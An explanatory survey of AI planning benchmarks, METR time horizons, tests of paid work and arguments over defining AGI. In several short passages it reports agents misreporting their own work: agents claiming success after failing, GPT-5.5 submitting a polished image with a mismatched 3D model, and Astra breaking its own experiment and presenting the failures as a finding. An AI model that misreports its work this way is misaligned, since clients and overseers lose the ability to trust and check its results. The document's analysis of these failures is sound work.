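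The result understates how well planning programs perform. Gemini did best on problems with repetitive solutions, but it solved only 16 of 45 problems about planetary rovers, while LAMA solved 34. Between them, the three planning programs in the study solved at least 253 problems. Each program used one processor core for at most 30 minutes and often finished in seconds, while the language models needed banks of specialised chips. Corrêa and colleagues also accepted any valid plan, however inefficient. They write that classical programs still have a decisive advantage when the task is to find the shortest plan.

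Even so, it is no longer accurate to say without qualification that language models can't plan. A haulage company with a precisely specified routing problem should still use a planning program, but most people don't have their problems written in PDDL, a formal language for such programs, and a language model can start from an ordinary request.

### Long plans and small errors

SokoBench, published in January 2026, seems to point the other way. Monti and colleagues reduced Sokoban to a straight corridor with one box, so the player only has to walk to the box and push it to the end. The three models they tested, DeepSeek R1, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss-120b, became much less accurate when the solution needed more than about 25 moves.

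Corrêa and colleagues found valid plans of over 200 steps, including a 1,729-step plan by GPT-5 for a lift-scheduling problem, so 25 moves can't be a general limit on language models. The difficulty in the corridor task is counting a long row of identical symbols. There is only one sensible direction to move, so the task doesn't test choosing between alternatives. Monti and colleagues attribute most of the failures to miscounting.

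They explain the decline with a formula. If each step independently succeeds with probability p and any error ruins the plan, a plan of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

A model that gets 99% of steps right therefore completes about 37% of 100-step plans. If it catches and repairs nine in ten of its errors before they do any harm, the uncorrected error rate falls from 1% to 0.1% per step, and it completes about 90%. Without those repairs, it has an even chance of completing a 69-step plan. That number of steps is a crude counterpart of a time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

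By the same formula, a model that is 99% reliable per step would have about a one in 35 million chance of getting all 1,729 steps of the lift problem right. GPT-5's effective error rate on that problem was surely far lower than 1%, perhaps because the steps were repetitive or because it corrected mistakes in its reasoning before answering.

Real errors often break the formula's assumptions. An unnecessary move in the block problem takes extra time but doesn't prevent success, while one wrong belief about a train timetable can spoil ten later steps. A check that misses one error also tends to miss others of the same type, so a reviewer who catches nine arithmetic mistakes in ten may miss every mistake about opening hours.

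### Itineraries that are almost right

*DeepPlanning* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, January 2026) tested models on planning trips of two to seven days. The model had to look up trains, hotels, opening hours and distances, then write a minute-by-minute schedule with costs. Software scored each plan on eight aspects of feasibility and checked whether it met all the traveller's requests. The best model, GPT-5.2, averaged 88.5% on feasibility and met every request in 83.3% of its plans, but only 35.0% of its plans were correct in every respect.

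Those figures are consistent if the mistakes were scattered almost at random. If each plan went through eight independent checks, each with an 88.5% pass rate, and then one with an 83.3% pass rate, about 31% of plans would have no mistakes.

By March, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had taken the lead on Qwen's *DeepPlanning* leaderboard, with 61.5% of its travel plans fully correct. Its scores on the separate parts were 86.1% and 80.3%, slightly lower than GPT-5.2's. If Claude's mistakes had been scattered across the plans, only about 24% would have been fully correct, so the mistakes must have been concentrated in fewer itineraries. Travellers would much prefer this pattern, which the average scores could not show.

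Zhang and colleagues examined 140 failed attempts by an older model, Claude Opus 4.5. The most common problem was fitting separate decisions together, for example when two activities overlapped. The model also tried to book four people onto a flight with two seats left. In a related shopping test, as with the three blocks, a step that looked worse by itself sometimes led to a better result, because a more expensive item qualified the whole basket for a discount.

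*Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang et al., 2026) compared writing a whole plan in advance with choosing the next few steps after seeing the results of earlier ones. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, was correct on 19.5% of whole plans and 57.6% of next steps. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 64.1% and 77.3%, and GPT-5 scored 74.5% and 77.4%. The whole-plan and next-step figures come from different cases, and a language model graded the answers, so small differences mean little. But Sun and colleagues found a consistent gap between the two skills when they tested both on the same 300 samples.

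GPT-5 did nearly as well on whole plans as on next steps until the researchers added irrelevant tools to the list it could choose from. Its success rate then fell by 22 points on whole plans and by about 7 on next steps. Unlike an agent that commits to a full plan, one that plans as it goes can see that a tool has returned something useless.

There is some evidence that judging single steps and judging whole plans are separate abilities. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave small open models eight types of planning question. Larger models, and models that reasoned for longer, were better at judging whether an action was allowed and what it would change. They were hardly better at judging whether a goal was reachable, or which intermediate states every successful plan must pass through. Strength in one ability did not make up for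 weakness in the other. The largest model had 27 billion adjustable weights, so the study doesn't show whether the leading models have the same weakness.

### When the best-looking step is a trap

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* that step-by-step reasoning is the wrong kind of process for planning. They treat a reasoning model as a "greedy" decision-maker, which scores each available action and takes the highest-scoring one.

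Their proof works by constructing a trap:

1. At some point the decision-maker prefers action a to action b.
2. Design a world in which a leads to a dead end worth nothing, while b leads to a reward of M.
3. The scores are the same as before, so the decision-maker chooses a and gets nothing.
4. M can be as large as we like, so the loss can be arbitrarily large.

Considering more options at once doesn't remove the danger. Beam search keeps a fixed number of the best-scoring partial plans, say five, and discards the rest. If five dead ends score higher than the one good path at the first step, it discards the good path. Simulating even one step ahead can avoid some traps that defeat every purely greedy method.

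The proof depends on scores that don't reflect later consequences. In the block problem, putting C on the table leaves two more moves, while putting B on C leaves four. A player who scored each move by the number of moves left after it could choose greedily and still be right every time. Looking ahead any fixed number of steps can also fail, because we can put the reward one step further away. The theorem proves that greedy choice can fail badly, but not how often a trained model's preferences will lead it into a trap.

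Wang and colleagues also tested models, mostly Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, on questions that required following several links through a network of facts. Accuracy fell quickly as the number of links grew, but more slowly when the system simulated the consequences of each choice. All the methods did about equally well when the researchers forced a correct first step, and all failed when they forced a tempting wrong one.

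This is convincing evidence about early mistakes in that system. The description may not fit current reasoning models, which can try an approach in their private reasoning and abandon it before they act. Corrêa and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro often solved block problems by first putting every block on the table and then building the towers from the bottom up. This sometimes takes more moves than necessary, but it always works and avoids the trap in the three-block problem. A good general strategy can therefore reduce the need to look ahead.

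### Search, tools and self-correction

Wang and colleagues' remedy, FLARE, simulates several possible futures, uses their outcomes to judge the first step, takes only that step, and then plans again. The small Llama model with FLARE often outperformed GPT-4o with ordinary step-by-step reasoning. But this kind of search requires predicting what each action will do. A chess program can use the rules of chess for this, whereas an agent negotiating with a supplier can only guess how the supplier will respond.

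Handing the search to a planning program solves a different part of the problem. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a system in which a language model translates a request into PDDL and a planning program finds the plan. Models that planned directly were competitive with this system on some kinds of problem, but their results varied much more from one kind to another.

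The translation can still go wrong. When Monti and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini a planning program for the corridor puzzles, its accuracy improved only modestly. Syntax errors were rare, with seven in 320 attempts. More often the model described a corridor of the wrong length, so the program returned a perfect plan for the wrong puzzle. A checker that used the same description would have approved the plan. An external checker therefore guarantees a plan only as far as the description of the situation is correct.

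Checkers can also help train models. In *PlanningBench*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) generated problems from more than 30 types of planning task and rewarded models for plans that passed automatic checks. The models then improved on travel-planning tests they had not been trained on. This counts against Monti and colleagues' suggestion that planning failures reflect inherent limits in the models' architecture. Training was more stable when a problem had a definite best answer, but many real planning problems don't have one.

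Self-correction depends on noticing that something is wrong. *PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, June 2026) tested this with 327 retail tasks and 1,665 software tools. The benchmark comes from a different team than PlanBench. The agent must find tools that supply each missing piece of information, such as an order's refund status. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 77.06% of tasks correct, and GPT-5.4 scored 51.90%. When the testers disabled useful tools and left only the longest route to each answer, GPT-5.4's score fell to 11.36%.

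Silent tool failures harmed performance most. An error message alerted the agent to a problem, but a nonsensical value, such as "tuna" for a refund status, often did not, and agents passed such values on to later steps. In 72.4% of GPT-5.4's failures, it made some progress, took a wrong step and never made progress again. Across the failed runs that Liu and colleagues analysed, the agent had already found a tool that would have helped before 78% of its unproductive steps, so a lack of options was seldom the reason.

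More attempts helped surprisingly little. Whenever an agent was about to stop with a wrong answer, the testers told it to keep exploring, up to five times. Most models gained less than five percentage points, even though the instruction was a strong hint that the answer was wrong. Repairing nine out of ten errors, as in the calculation above, would take much better error detection than these agents had.

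Sun and colleagues found that revision improved whole plans considerably but helped less with single steps, where models sometimes replaced a correct decision with a wrong one. They also gave models tasks that had no solution. GPT-5 refused 80% of those with contradictory requirements, but only 40% of those with essential information missing. It attempted the rest when it should have asked a question or stopped.

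### GPT-6 Astra and its rivals

Most of these experiments used models that newer ones have since overtaken. In *MindTopo*, Ge, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra in September on visual puzzles about connections, enclosures and knots. In the planning tasks, the model had to rotate pipes until they connected, untangle ropes or fence in a moving cat, and it saw a new picture after every move. Astra solved 49.8% of these tasks, compared with 19.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

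Astra answered 59.5% of the benchmark's separate reasoning questions correctly, and all 13 models did better on these questions than on the planning tasks. The two sets use different puzzles, so the gap may partly reflect differences in difficulty. The comparison with people is more informative. Annotators who tried an earlier version scored at least 83% on every type of task, and even the best model scored lower than they did on the easier half of the current version. Astra untangled the ropes in only 20.7% of attempts, although it scored nearly perfectly on ARC-AGI-3's interactive games with OpenAI's harness. Some of its failures may come from misreading the pictures rather than from bad planning, but a robot sorting cables would need to see accurately and plan well.

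*MobilePA-Bench* (2026) tests agents that plan tasks on mobile devices. The leading models score almost the same overall, with Astra at 76.9%, Claude Opus 5 at 75.7% and Claude Fable 5 at 74.5%. They differ much more on individual abilities. Astra leads Fable 93.3% to 69.0% on using ready-made skills but trails it 53.9% to 68.5% on working with other agents. A company that wants a model to divide a job among several assistants would probably do better with Fable, despite its lower overall score.

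## Do strong test results carry over to real work?

Most of the tests described so far give the system exact instructions and everything it needs, then check the answer automatically. Paid work often differs in all three respects. A client's request may be vague, a crucial fact may be in an old email, and the client may be the only judge of the result. Workers can also ask colleagues for help and remember what went wrong before, while a system being tested usually starts each task afresh.

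The way people build benchmarks widens the gap between test results and real work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) point out in *We tried to automate Epoch* that designers often set the difficulty to separate new models from old ones, rather than models from people, and prefer tasks that are easy to grade. Developers sometimes train models on material that resembles the test. A rising score can therefore reflect real progress but still be a poor guide to whether a model can do somebody's job.

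### Task length in human working time

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, proposed a more meaningful scale, the time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how to find a model's horizon:

1. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to complete each task as quickly as they can. The geometric mean of the successful times becomes the task's length, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the length is two hours.
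2. The model attempts each task six times with suitable tools, and reviewers check whether it cheated.
3. METR fits an S-shaped "logistic" curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the task's length.
4. The time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

With task lengths on a logarithmic scale, the curve has the formula

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where t is the human time, h is the time horizon and b controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. The horizon measures difficulty, not how long the model works, and models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A thousand separate one-hour problems don't count as a thousand-hour task either, because a thousand people could do them in an hour.

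In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The best horizon in March 2025 was about an hour. It now doubles about every 3.6 months, growing roughly tenfold a year. METR needed the new tasks because it considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the old ones.

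The growth rate is more certain than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But if those times were systematically wrong by as much as individual people typically differ, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3, so the 27-hour horizon could be as short as 12 hours or as long as 62.

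The 27-hour figure is based on how long tasks take human testers who know as little about each project as a new employee or a freelancer. Someone who already knew the software would finish sooner. Nearly all the tasks involve computing, and METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across different kinds of paid work.

### What a 50% success rate leaves out

A 50% success rate would be too low for work such as bookkeeping, so METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which is much shorter. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. These two points determine the curve, so we can calculate the horizons it implies at higher success rates. The last column assumes an equally steep curve for a model with a 27-hour horizon.

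| Required success rate | GPT-5 | A model with a 27-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes | 27 hours |
| 80% | 25 minutes | 5 hours |
| 90% | 9 minutes | 1 hour 50 minutes |
| 99% | 30 seconds | 6 minutes |

The 99% row is only an illustration. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. To be reasonably sure that a system succeeds at least 99% of the time, testers need about 300 attempts without a failure.

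The table may be too pessimistic for someone with a narrow need, because a model that succeeds on 50% of attempts across a range of tasks can still be reliable on some of them. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A company whose work resembled the tasks GPT-5 always completed would get far better results than the average. It would have to confirm this with its own trials, though, because a model with an 80% chance of success on a task still has about a one in four chance of succeeding six times in a row.

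Time horizons seem to be much shorter on companies' own work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares OpenAI's and Google's published data on their internal use of AI with estimates extrapolated from METR's chart. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's for the same models. For the best models in September, he compares an extrapolated horizon of 26.7 hours with one that works out to about 12 minutes inside OpenAI.

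That last comparison exaggerates the conflict with METR, because METR's newest measurement of 27 hours is for 50% success, not 80%. If METR's 80% horizon is about five hours, as in the table, it is still 25 times OpenAI's figure. Part of the remaining difference may come from requests that nobody could have fulfilled, an objection Naam discusses, whereas METR's tasks are self-contained and clearly specified. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result than when automatic tests do.

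### Would a client accept the work?

The Remote Labor Index tests AI systems on real freelance projects, including architectural drawings, animated advertisements and data analysis. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with what a paid professional delivered. The "automation rate" is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best rate was 2.5% when the index appeared. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%.

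Some of that increase comes from better harnesses. Agents now have a full desktop with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent that criticises the work until it passes. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other new models, because it costs more to run. But Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 scored only 8.3% and 6.3% with similar harnesses, so much of Fable 5's lead probably comes from the model.

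One project asked for a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture and submitted it with a crude 3D model that didn't match. An evaluator had to open the 3D file to notice. When the Center for AI Safety tried using an AI agent as the judge, the agent accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times as many as human evaluators did. The agent's decisions had closely matched people's for older models, so a company that replaces its reviewers with AI could become less able to spot bad work as the work starts to look better.

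Human working time, which METR uses to measure difficulty, predicts it reasonably well for software but not for freelance work in general. On these projects, models were no less successful at jobs that took people longer. They could finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but they failed to transcribe music, which a skilled musician does quickly.

OpenAI's GDPval has a similar standard of success. Professionals from 44 occupations compare an AI's documents, spreadsheets and presentations with a human expert's, without knowing which is which. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 matched or beat the expert in 70.9% of comparisons. The same model's automation rate on the Remote Labor Index was 2.5%. Most of the difference probably comes from the tasks, since GDPval's include the background material and require the sort of office document that language models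 are best at producing. But OpenAI also designed the test and reported its own model's score, which is a reason to give more weight to results from outsiders.

### Finding the rules as well as following them

AutomationBench, built by Zapier, which sells automation tools, tests office administration using 47 simulated business applications. In an example from Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*, an agent receives a message that the Meridian Corp deal has closed, with instructions to record it and notify the right team. The customer database contains three companies with nearly identical names. A spreadsheet lists two exchange rates, and only the newer one gives the correct value of $156,000. The rules about whom to notify are in an email that the instructions don't quote, and one rule applies only because the customer's parent company has an open urgent complaint.

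The agent passes only if it changes the right record, sends the correct details to the right two teams and sends nothing to three other teams. Software checks these results and ignores the agent's own account of its work. This matters because agents often report success when they have failed. In one analysis, Anthropic's Opus did so in 72% of its failures, GPT-5.4 in 84% and Google's Gemini in 91%.

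Scores have risen quickly. eChai Ventures reproduces an announcement by Zapier's chief executive that GPT-6 Astra scored 41.4% in September, compared with 28.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On the leaderboard at the start of December, versions of Gemini 4 led in five of the six departments, with 68% in marketing and operations but only 46% in customer support. GPT-6.2 Astra led in human resources with 43%. A company could reasonably decide differently for different departments.

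Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the requirements that Epoch would expect an employee to meet. Hong and colleagues count this as failure because a manager would have rejected or sent back the work on every task. In one pilot experiment, Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then presented those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

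In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that these two newer models and four others also failed to meet the standard. However, Epoch had removed a simple chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it at the first attempt. If researchers remove each task once AI masters it, the scores cover only the remaining tasks and understate how much of the original job AI can do.

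| Test | Result | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval | GPT-5.2 matched or beat experts in 70.9% of comparisons (December 2025) | OpenAI, which developed both the model and the test |
| Remote Labor Index | Claude Fable 5 completed 15.8% of projects acceptably (July 2026) | Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs |
| Agents' Last Exam | GPT-5.5 passed 24.0% of tasks (June 2026) | University of California, Berkeley |
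| AutomationBench | The best models passed 43–68%, depending on the department (December 2026) | Zapier, which owns the test |
| Epoch's office tasks | The best models met 65% of requirements (October 2026) | Epoch AI |

Agents' Last Exam consists of long professional tasks that more than 300 specialists helped create. The Executive Brief's *GPT-5.5 tops Agents' Last Exam with 24.0%* reports that many models scored zero on the hardest tasks. OpenAI has since said that Astra set a new record on the exam, so 24.0% is no longer the top score.

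### Tasks with no answer key

A verifiable task is one whose answer can be checked easily and objectively, such as writing a program that has tests. Developers can train models on such tasks by automatically rewarding correct answers, millions of times if necessary. They can't do this for a task like choosing a research topic, because it may take years to learn whether the choice was good. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. When they had leading agents carry out open-ended AI research and write it up, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers.

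*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports a similar weakness. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. They remain weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding, so a strong coding result is a poor guide to how well a model will judge ideas.

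It is less clear whether the gap is growing. The best score on the Remote Labor Index, which people judge by eye, has risen sixfold in under a year. That is a smaller gain in percentage points than Astra's on ARC-AGI-3's games, but it doesn't suggest that progress on open-ended work has stalled. Agents also struggle with some easily checked work. The best ones still fail at least a third of the tasks on AutomationBench, even though software can grade every task perfectly. Being easy to check makes a task easier to train for, but an agent must still work out what the task requires.

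The remaining failures may be getting harder to describe. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, defines AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, and considers Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" there. He thinks its weak spots are no longer simple errors or invented facts. Failures on Epoch's cluttered graphics fit this view better than failures on AutomationBench, where agents still update the wrong record and report that they have finished.

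### Learning on the job

A new employee is often little use in the first month and becomes valuable by learning how the organisation works. Language models mostly don't learn this way, because their weights stay fixed after training. An agent can keep notes or search old conversations, but this doesn't change the underlying model. For this reason, Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 zero out of ten for storing long-term memories.

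The interviewer Dwarkesh Patel argued in 2025 that AI systems' inability to learn on the job is the main obstacle to replacing office workers. He compared instructing them to teaching the saxophone by letting a student play once, writing down what went wrong, and handing the notes to a new student who has never played. No notes would be enough, because the skill comes from practice.

The saxophone comparison fits some kinds of knowledge but not others. A written note is enough to remind an agent that the newest exchange rate is the correct one. House style, like playing the saxophone, is harder to teach through notes. Epoch gave Fable 5.1 many examples of its graphics, but the model still crammed too much information into its own chart, while a human designer produced a clean and simple one. Astra's notes on the ARC-AGI-3 games suggest that written memory can help a model make a lot of progress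 when the rules are fixed and each discovery fits in a line of text.

None of the tests of paid work described here can show whether an agent learns on the job. AutomationBench creates a new company for every task, and the Remote Labor Index treats each project separately. A better test would give the same agent similar work for three months, correct its mistakes as a manager would, and measure whether it makes fewer of them. Until someone publishes such results for current models, it will remain uncertain whether on-the-job learning requires a new kind of model or only better note-taking.

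### Ten tasks for a sceptic

At the end of 2024, Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, made a public bet on ten tasks. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, and a panel of judges will decide the result. The table compares each task with evidence from 2026.

| Task | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes | No decisive test |
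| Answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text | No decisive test |
| Write engaging short biographies without invented facts | Doubtful, since models still invent some facts |
| Master the basics of almost any new video game within hours | Probably met or close |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases | Doubtful, for the same reason as biographies |
| Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert | Unproven |
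| Write books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize | No accepted example |
| Write screenplays worthy of an Oscar | No accepted example |
| Make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize | Arguable, after the mathematical proofs of 2026 |
| Translate any published mathematical proof into a form a computer can check | Close, since Astra did this for the Navier–Stokes proof |

Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that within six months the best models went from struggling with the strategy game *Slay the Spire* to winning over 90% of their attempts at its basic difficulty. Because the game is well known, this result is better evidence of skill than of fast learning.

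The programming task shows why an impressive demonstration may not count. In May 2026, Google announced that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Kapoor and Narayanan and their co-authors noted that the prompt was thousands of lines long, which a non-expert is unlikely to write. Google had not released the prompt or the code, and did not check whether the agents had copied one of the many student operating systems available online. The demonstration does suggest that agents can work on a large project for a long time without getting stuck.

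Marcus can still win the bet even if AI becomes extremely useful. Three of the ten tasks call for prize-winning books, screenplays or discoveries, so a system that did everything else would complete only seven, one short of the eight needed. Hardly any human could complete eight either, so the list is a better test of AI progress than of whether AI matches an ordinary person. A law firm would learn much more from the result on legal briefs than from the total.

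### Unreliable models or slow organisations?

AI's effects on the wider economy were still modest in 2026. In May, Kapoor and Narayanan cited the journalist Derek Thompson's observation that American economic growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that seemed easy to automate. The effects may be modest because the models aren't reliable enough, or because organisations change slowly however good the models are.

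Kapoor and colleagues favour the second explanation. Companies need time to turn a model into a product, reorganise work around it and satisfy regulators. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. Kapoor and colleagues also point to resistance to self-driving cars, which they say are safer than human drivers, as evidence that reliability is not the only obstacle.

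Caution can also be a sensible response to unreliability. *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool had looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. A hospital would have been right to wait for independent results, even though it would have seemed slow to adopt the tool.

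Whether an AI saves time depends on both how often it is right and how long its work takes to check. Suppose a task takes an employee 60 minutes. An AI drafts the work in almost no time, the employee checks it, and if it is wrong the employee does the task from scratch. If checking takes 15 minutes, the AI saves time on average when it is right more than 25% of the time, but if checking takes 50 minutes, it has to be right more than 83% of the time. A company that finds a quicker way to check can therefore save time with a model that would save its competitors none, provided that the checks catch the errors.

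AI laboratories are the best place to see what happens when organisations do adapt, because their staff know the models well and much of their work is code that a computer can test. METR studied one laboratory in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the summary in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate. If the estimate is roughly right, models that fail many realistic tasks on their own can still help skilled people achieve much more.

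Unreliability seems to be the main obstacle to handing whole jobs over to AI at present. In July, the best agent produced acceptable work on fewer than one in six freelance projects, and a firm that had already reorganised itself to use AI would have faced the same limit. For smaller tasks that models already do well, the obstacle is more likely to be that organisations are slow to change. Epoch, a small group that studies AI, began using it for simple charts soon after a model could make them, but a bank or a ministry would probably take much longer.

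## Is there a threshold between narrow and general systems?

In 2026, AI models helped to solve famous mathematical problems, yet in July the best agent produced acceptable work on fewer than one in six freelance projects. People can agree on facts like these and still disagree about whether they make a system general. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that this happened in 2023, after Microsoft researchers reported "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4. Supporters and critics of the claim largely agreed about what the model had done, but not about whether that made it general. Some researchers think the line between narrow and general AI is real but blurred, while others think it doesn't exist or doesn't matter.

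### A vague line can still be real

Words like "life" and "health" have no exact boundary. Biologists disagree about whether viruses are alive, but we can know that a dog is alive and a stone isn't without settling that question. "General intelligence" could work the same way, so Chen and colleagues can admit that any exact threshold would be arbitrary and still argue that current models have general intelligence.

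In June 2026 the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving compared reaching AGI to driving to the Bay Area, the region around San Francisco. A driver leaving Chicago only needs to know that the Bay Area is to the west. Near the end of the journey, the passengers may argue about whether an outlying town belongs to it. The Bay Area is still a real destination, but by then they need a street address, and the region's name no longer helps.

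Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, uses a similar picture to argue for dropping the term AGI. She describes it as a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. In the early 2000s every system was far outside the cloud, so the term was useful for referring to something much more capable. She thinks today's best systems are inside it, meeting some definitions and falling well short of others. Systems would meet all the definitions at about the same time if every ability reached the human level together, but progress has been uneven. If most abilities reached that level in 2026 and the last one in 2036, systems would meet a definition that requires "most" tasks ten years before one that requires "all".

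People can disagree about whether a system is AGI even when they use the same definition. Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter edited by the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, reports that the policy writer Dean Ball thought Claude Opus 4.5 at least met the definition in OpenAI's charter. Cotra and many others disagreed.

Biologists can usually ignore the boundary of life because viruses are an exception among mostly clear cases, but the borderline cases for AGI are the leading models, which are the systems people most need to make decisions about. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* adds that "intelligence" may be what the philosopher W. B. Gallie called an essentially contested concept, one that both describes and evaluates. For example, two critics can agree about every brushstroke in a painting and still disagree about whether it is art. If arguments about AGI are similar, further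 test results won't settle them, although tests can still rule out clearly narrow systems, such as a pocket calculator.

### Why AGI may not be a milestone

A blurred line could still matter if crossing it had sudden effects. *AGI is not a milestone*, a May 2025 essay by Kapoor and Narayanan in their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, argues that it wouldn't. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, which was a real milestone for its builders. Its explosion was unmistakable, and it quickly changed world politics. They expect AGI to be hard to recognise and to have no immediate effect, because organisations will adapt slowly, as they did to electricity and computing, which took decades to spread.

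Kapoor and Narayanan also separate capability from power. Capability is how well a system can carry out a task, while power is its ability to change its surroundings, which depends on what people let it do. A model might design an excellent drug trial, for example, but it can't run one unless a hospital gives it access to patients. They therefore think the definition in OpenAI's charter describes the world rather than a system, and that no laboratory test could establish that a system meets it. This is a good reason to distrust a developer's claim on launch day that its system is AGI. The argument applies less to jobs that people do entirely on a computer, because an employer can give the system the work and check the results.

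The argument is weakest where an effect doesn't depend on many organisations changing. Criminals can use a new hacking ability without waiting for regulators or retraining a workforce, and an AI laboratory can use its own models to speed up its research. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that some effects might be sudden if AI systems could repeatedly improve themselves, and they want early warning systems for this. They don't think AGI is the right warning sign, because a system could meet common definitions of AGI while being far from improving itself, or be close to improving itself without meeting those definitions. By November 2026, Kapoor and colleagues had made measuring progress towards self-improvement one of their four main research directions.

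*AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI transforms the world within a few years, forecasts much faster change. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the same forecasters, rejects the premise that advanced AI will spread slowly. But the two groups found more agreement than they had expected when they wrote a joint statement in November 2025, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. It defines "strong AGI" as systems that learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as the best humans, but faster and more cheaply. Both groups accepted that if such systems were developed and deployed within a decade, the results would not be normal at all.

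Kapoor and Narayanan can accept this because they doubt that strong AGI could be created in a laboratory. They expect it to require long experience in the real world, which would slow its arrival. Their claim that AGI is not a milestone therefore depends partly on a forecast, and forecasts about AI have been unreliable. The joint statement also predicted that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. The mathematical results of 2026 already make that prediction look too cautious.

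### Are people general?

Goldfeder and colleagues, including Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks, question the human standard on which most definitions of AGI rely. They argue that humans are specialists who can't see their own blind spots. The chess champion Magnus Carlsen, for example, is far better at chess than most people but much worse than an ordinary chess program. Walking and seeing are complex, but they feel easy to us because our ancestors needed them to survive.

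Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have objected that the human brain can in principle learn anything a computer can calculate, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real people have limited amounts of all three and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. The reply is correct, but it sets a strange standard for everyday use, where an employer can call an accountant versatile without claiming that she could handle most possible problems.

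Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", which they would measure by how quickly a system acquires new skills. This avoids an endless list of tests, but speed alone isn't enough to rank two systems. Suppose one system reaches 80% accuracy on a new task in an hour and then stops improving, while another needs a week but reaches 99%. The better choice depends on the accuracy the job requires. Goldfeder and colleagues also want systems to learn useful tasks that humans can't do, but they don't define "useful", so it is unclear which tasks count. Their definition also still contains a threshold, and it is higher than in many definitions of AGI because a system must be able to surpass humans at *any* human task.

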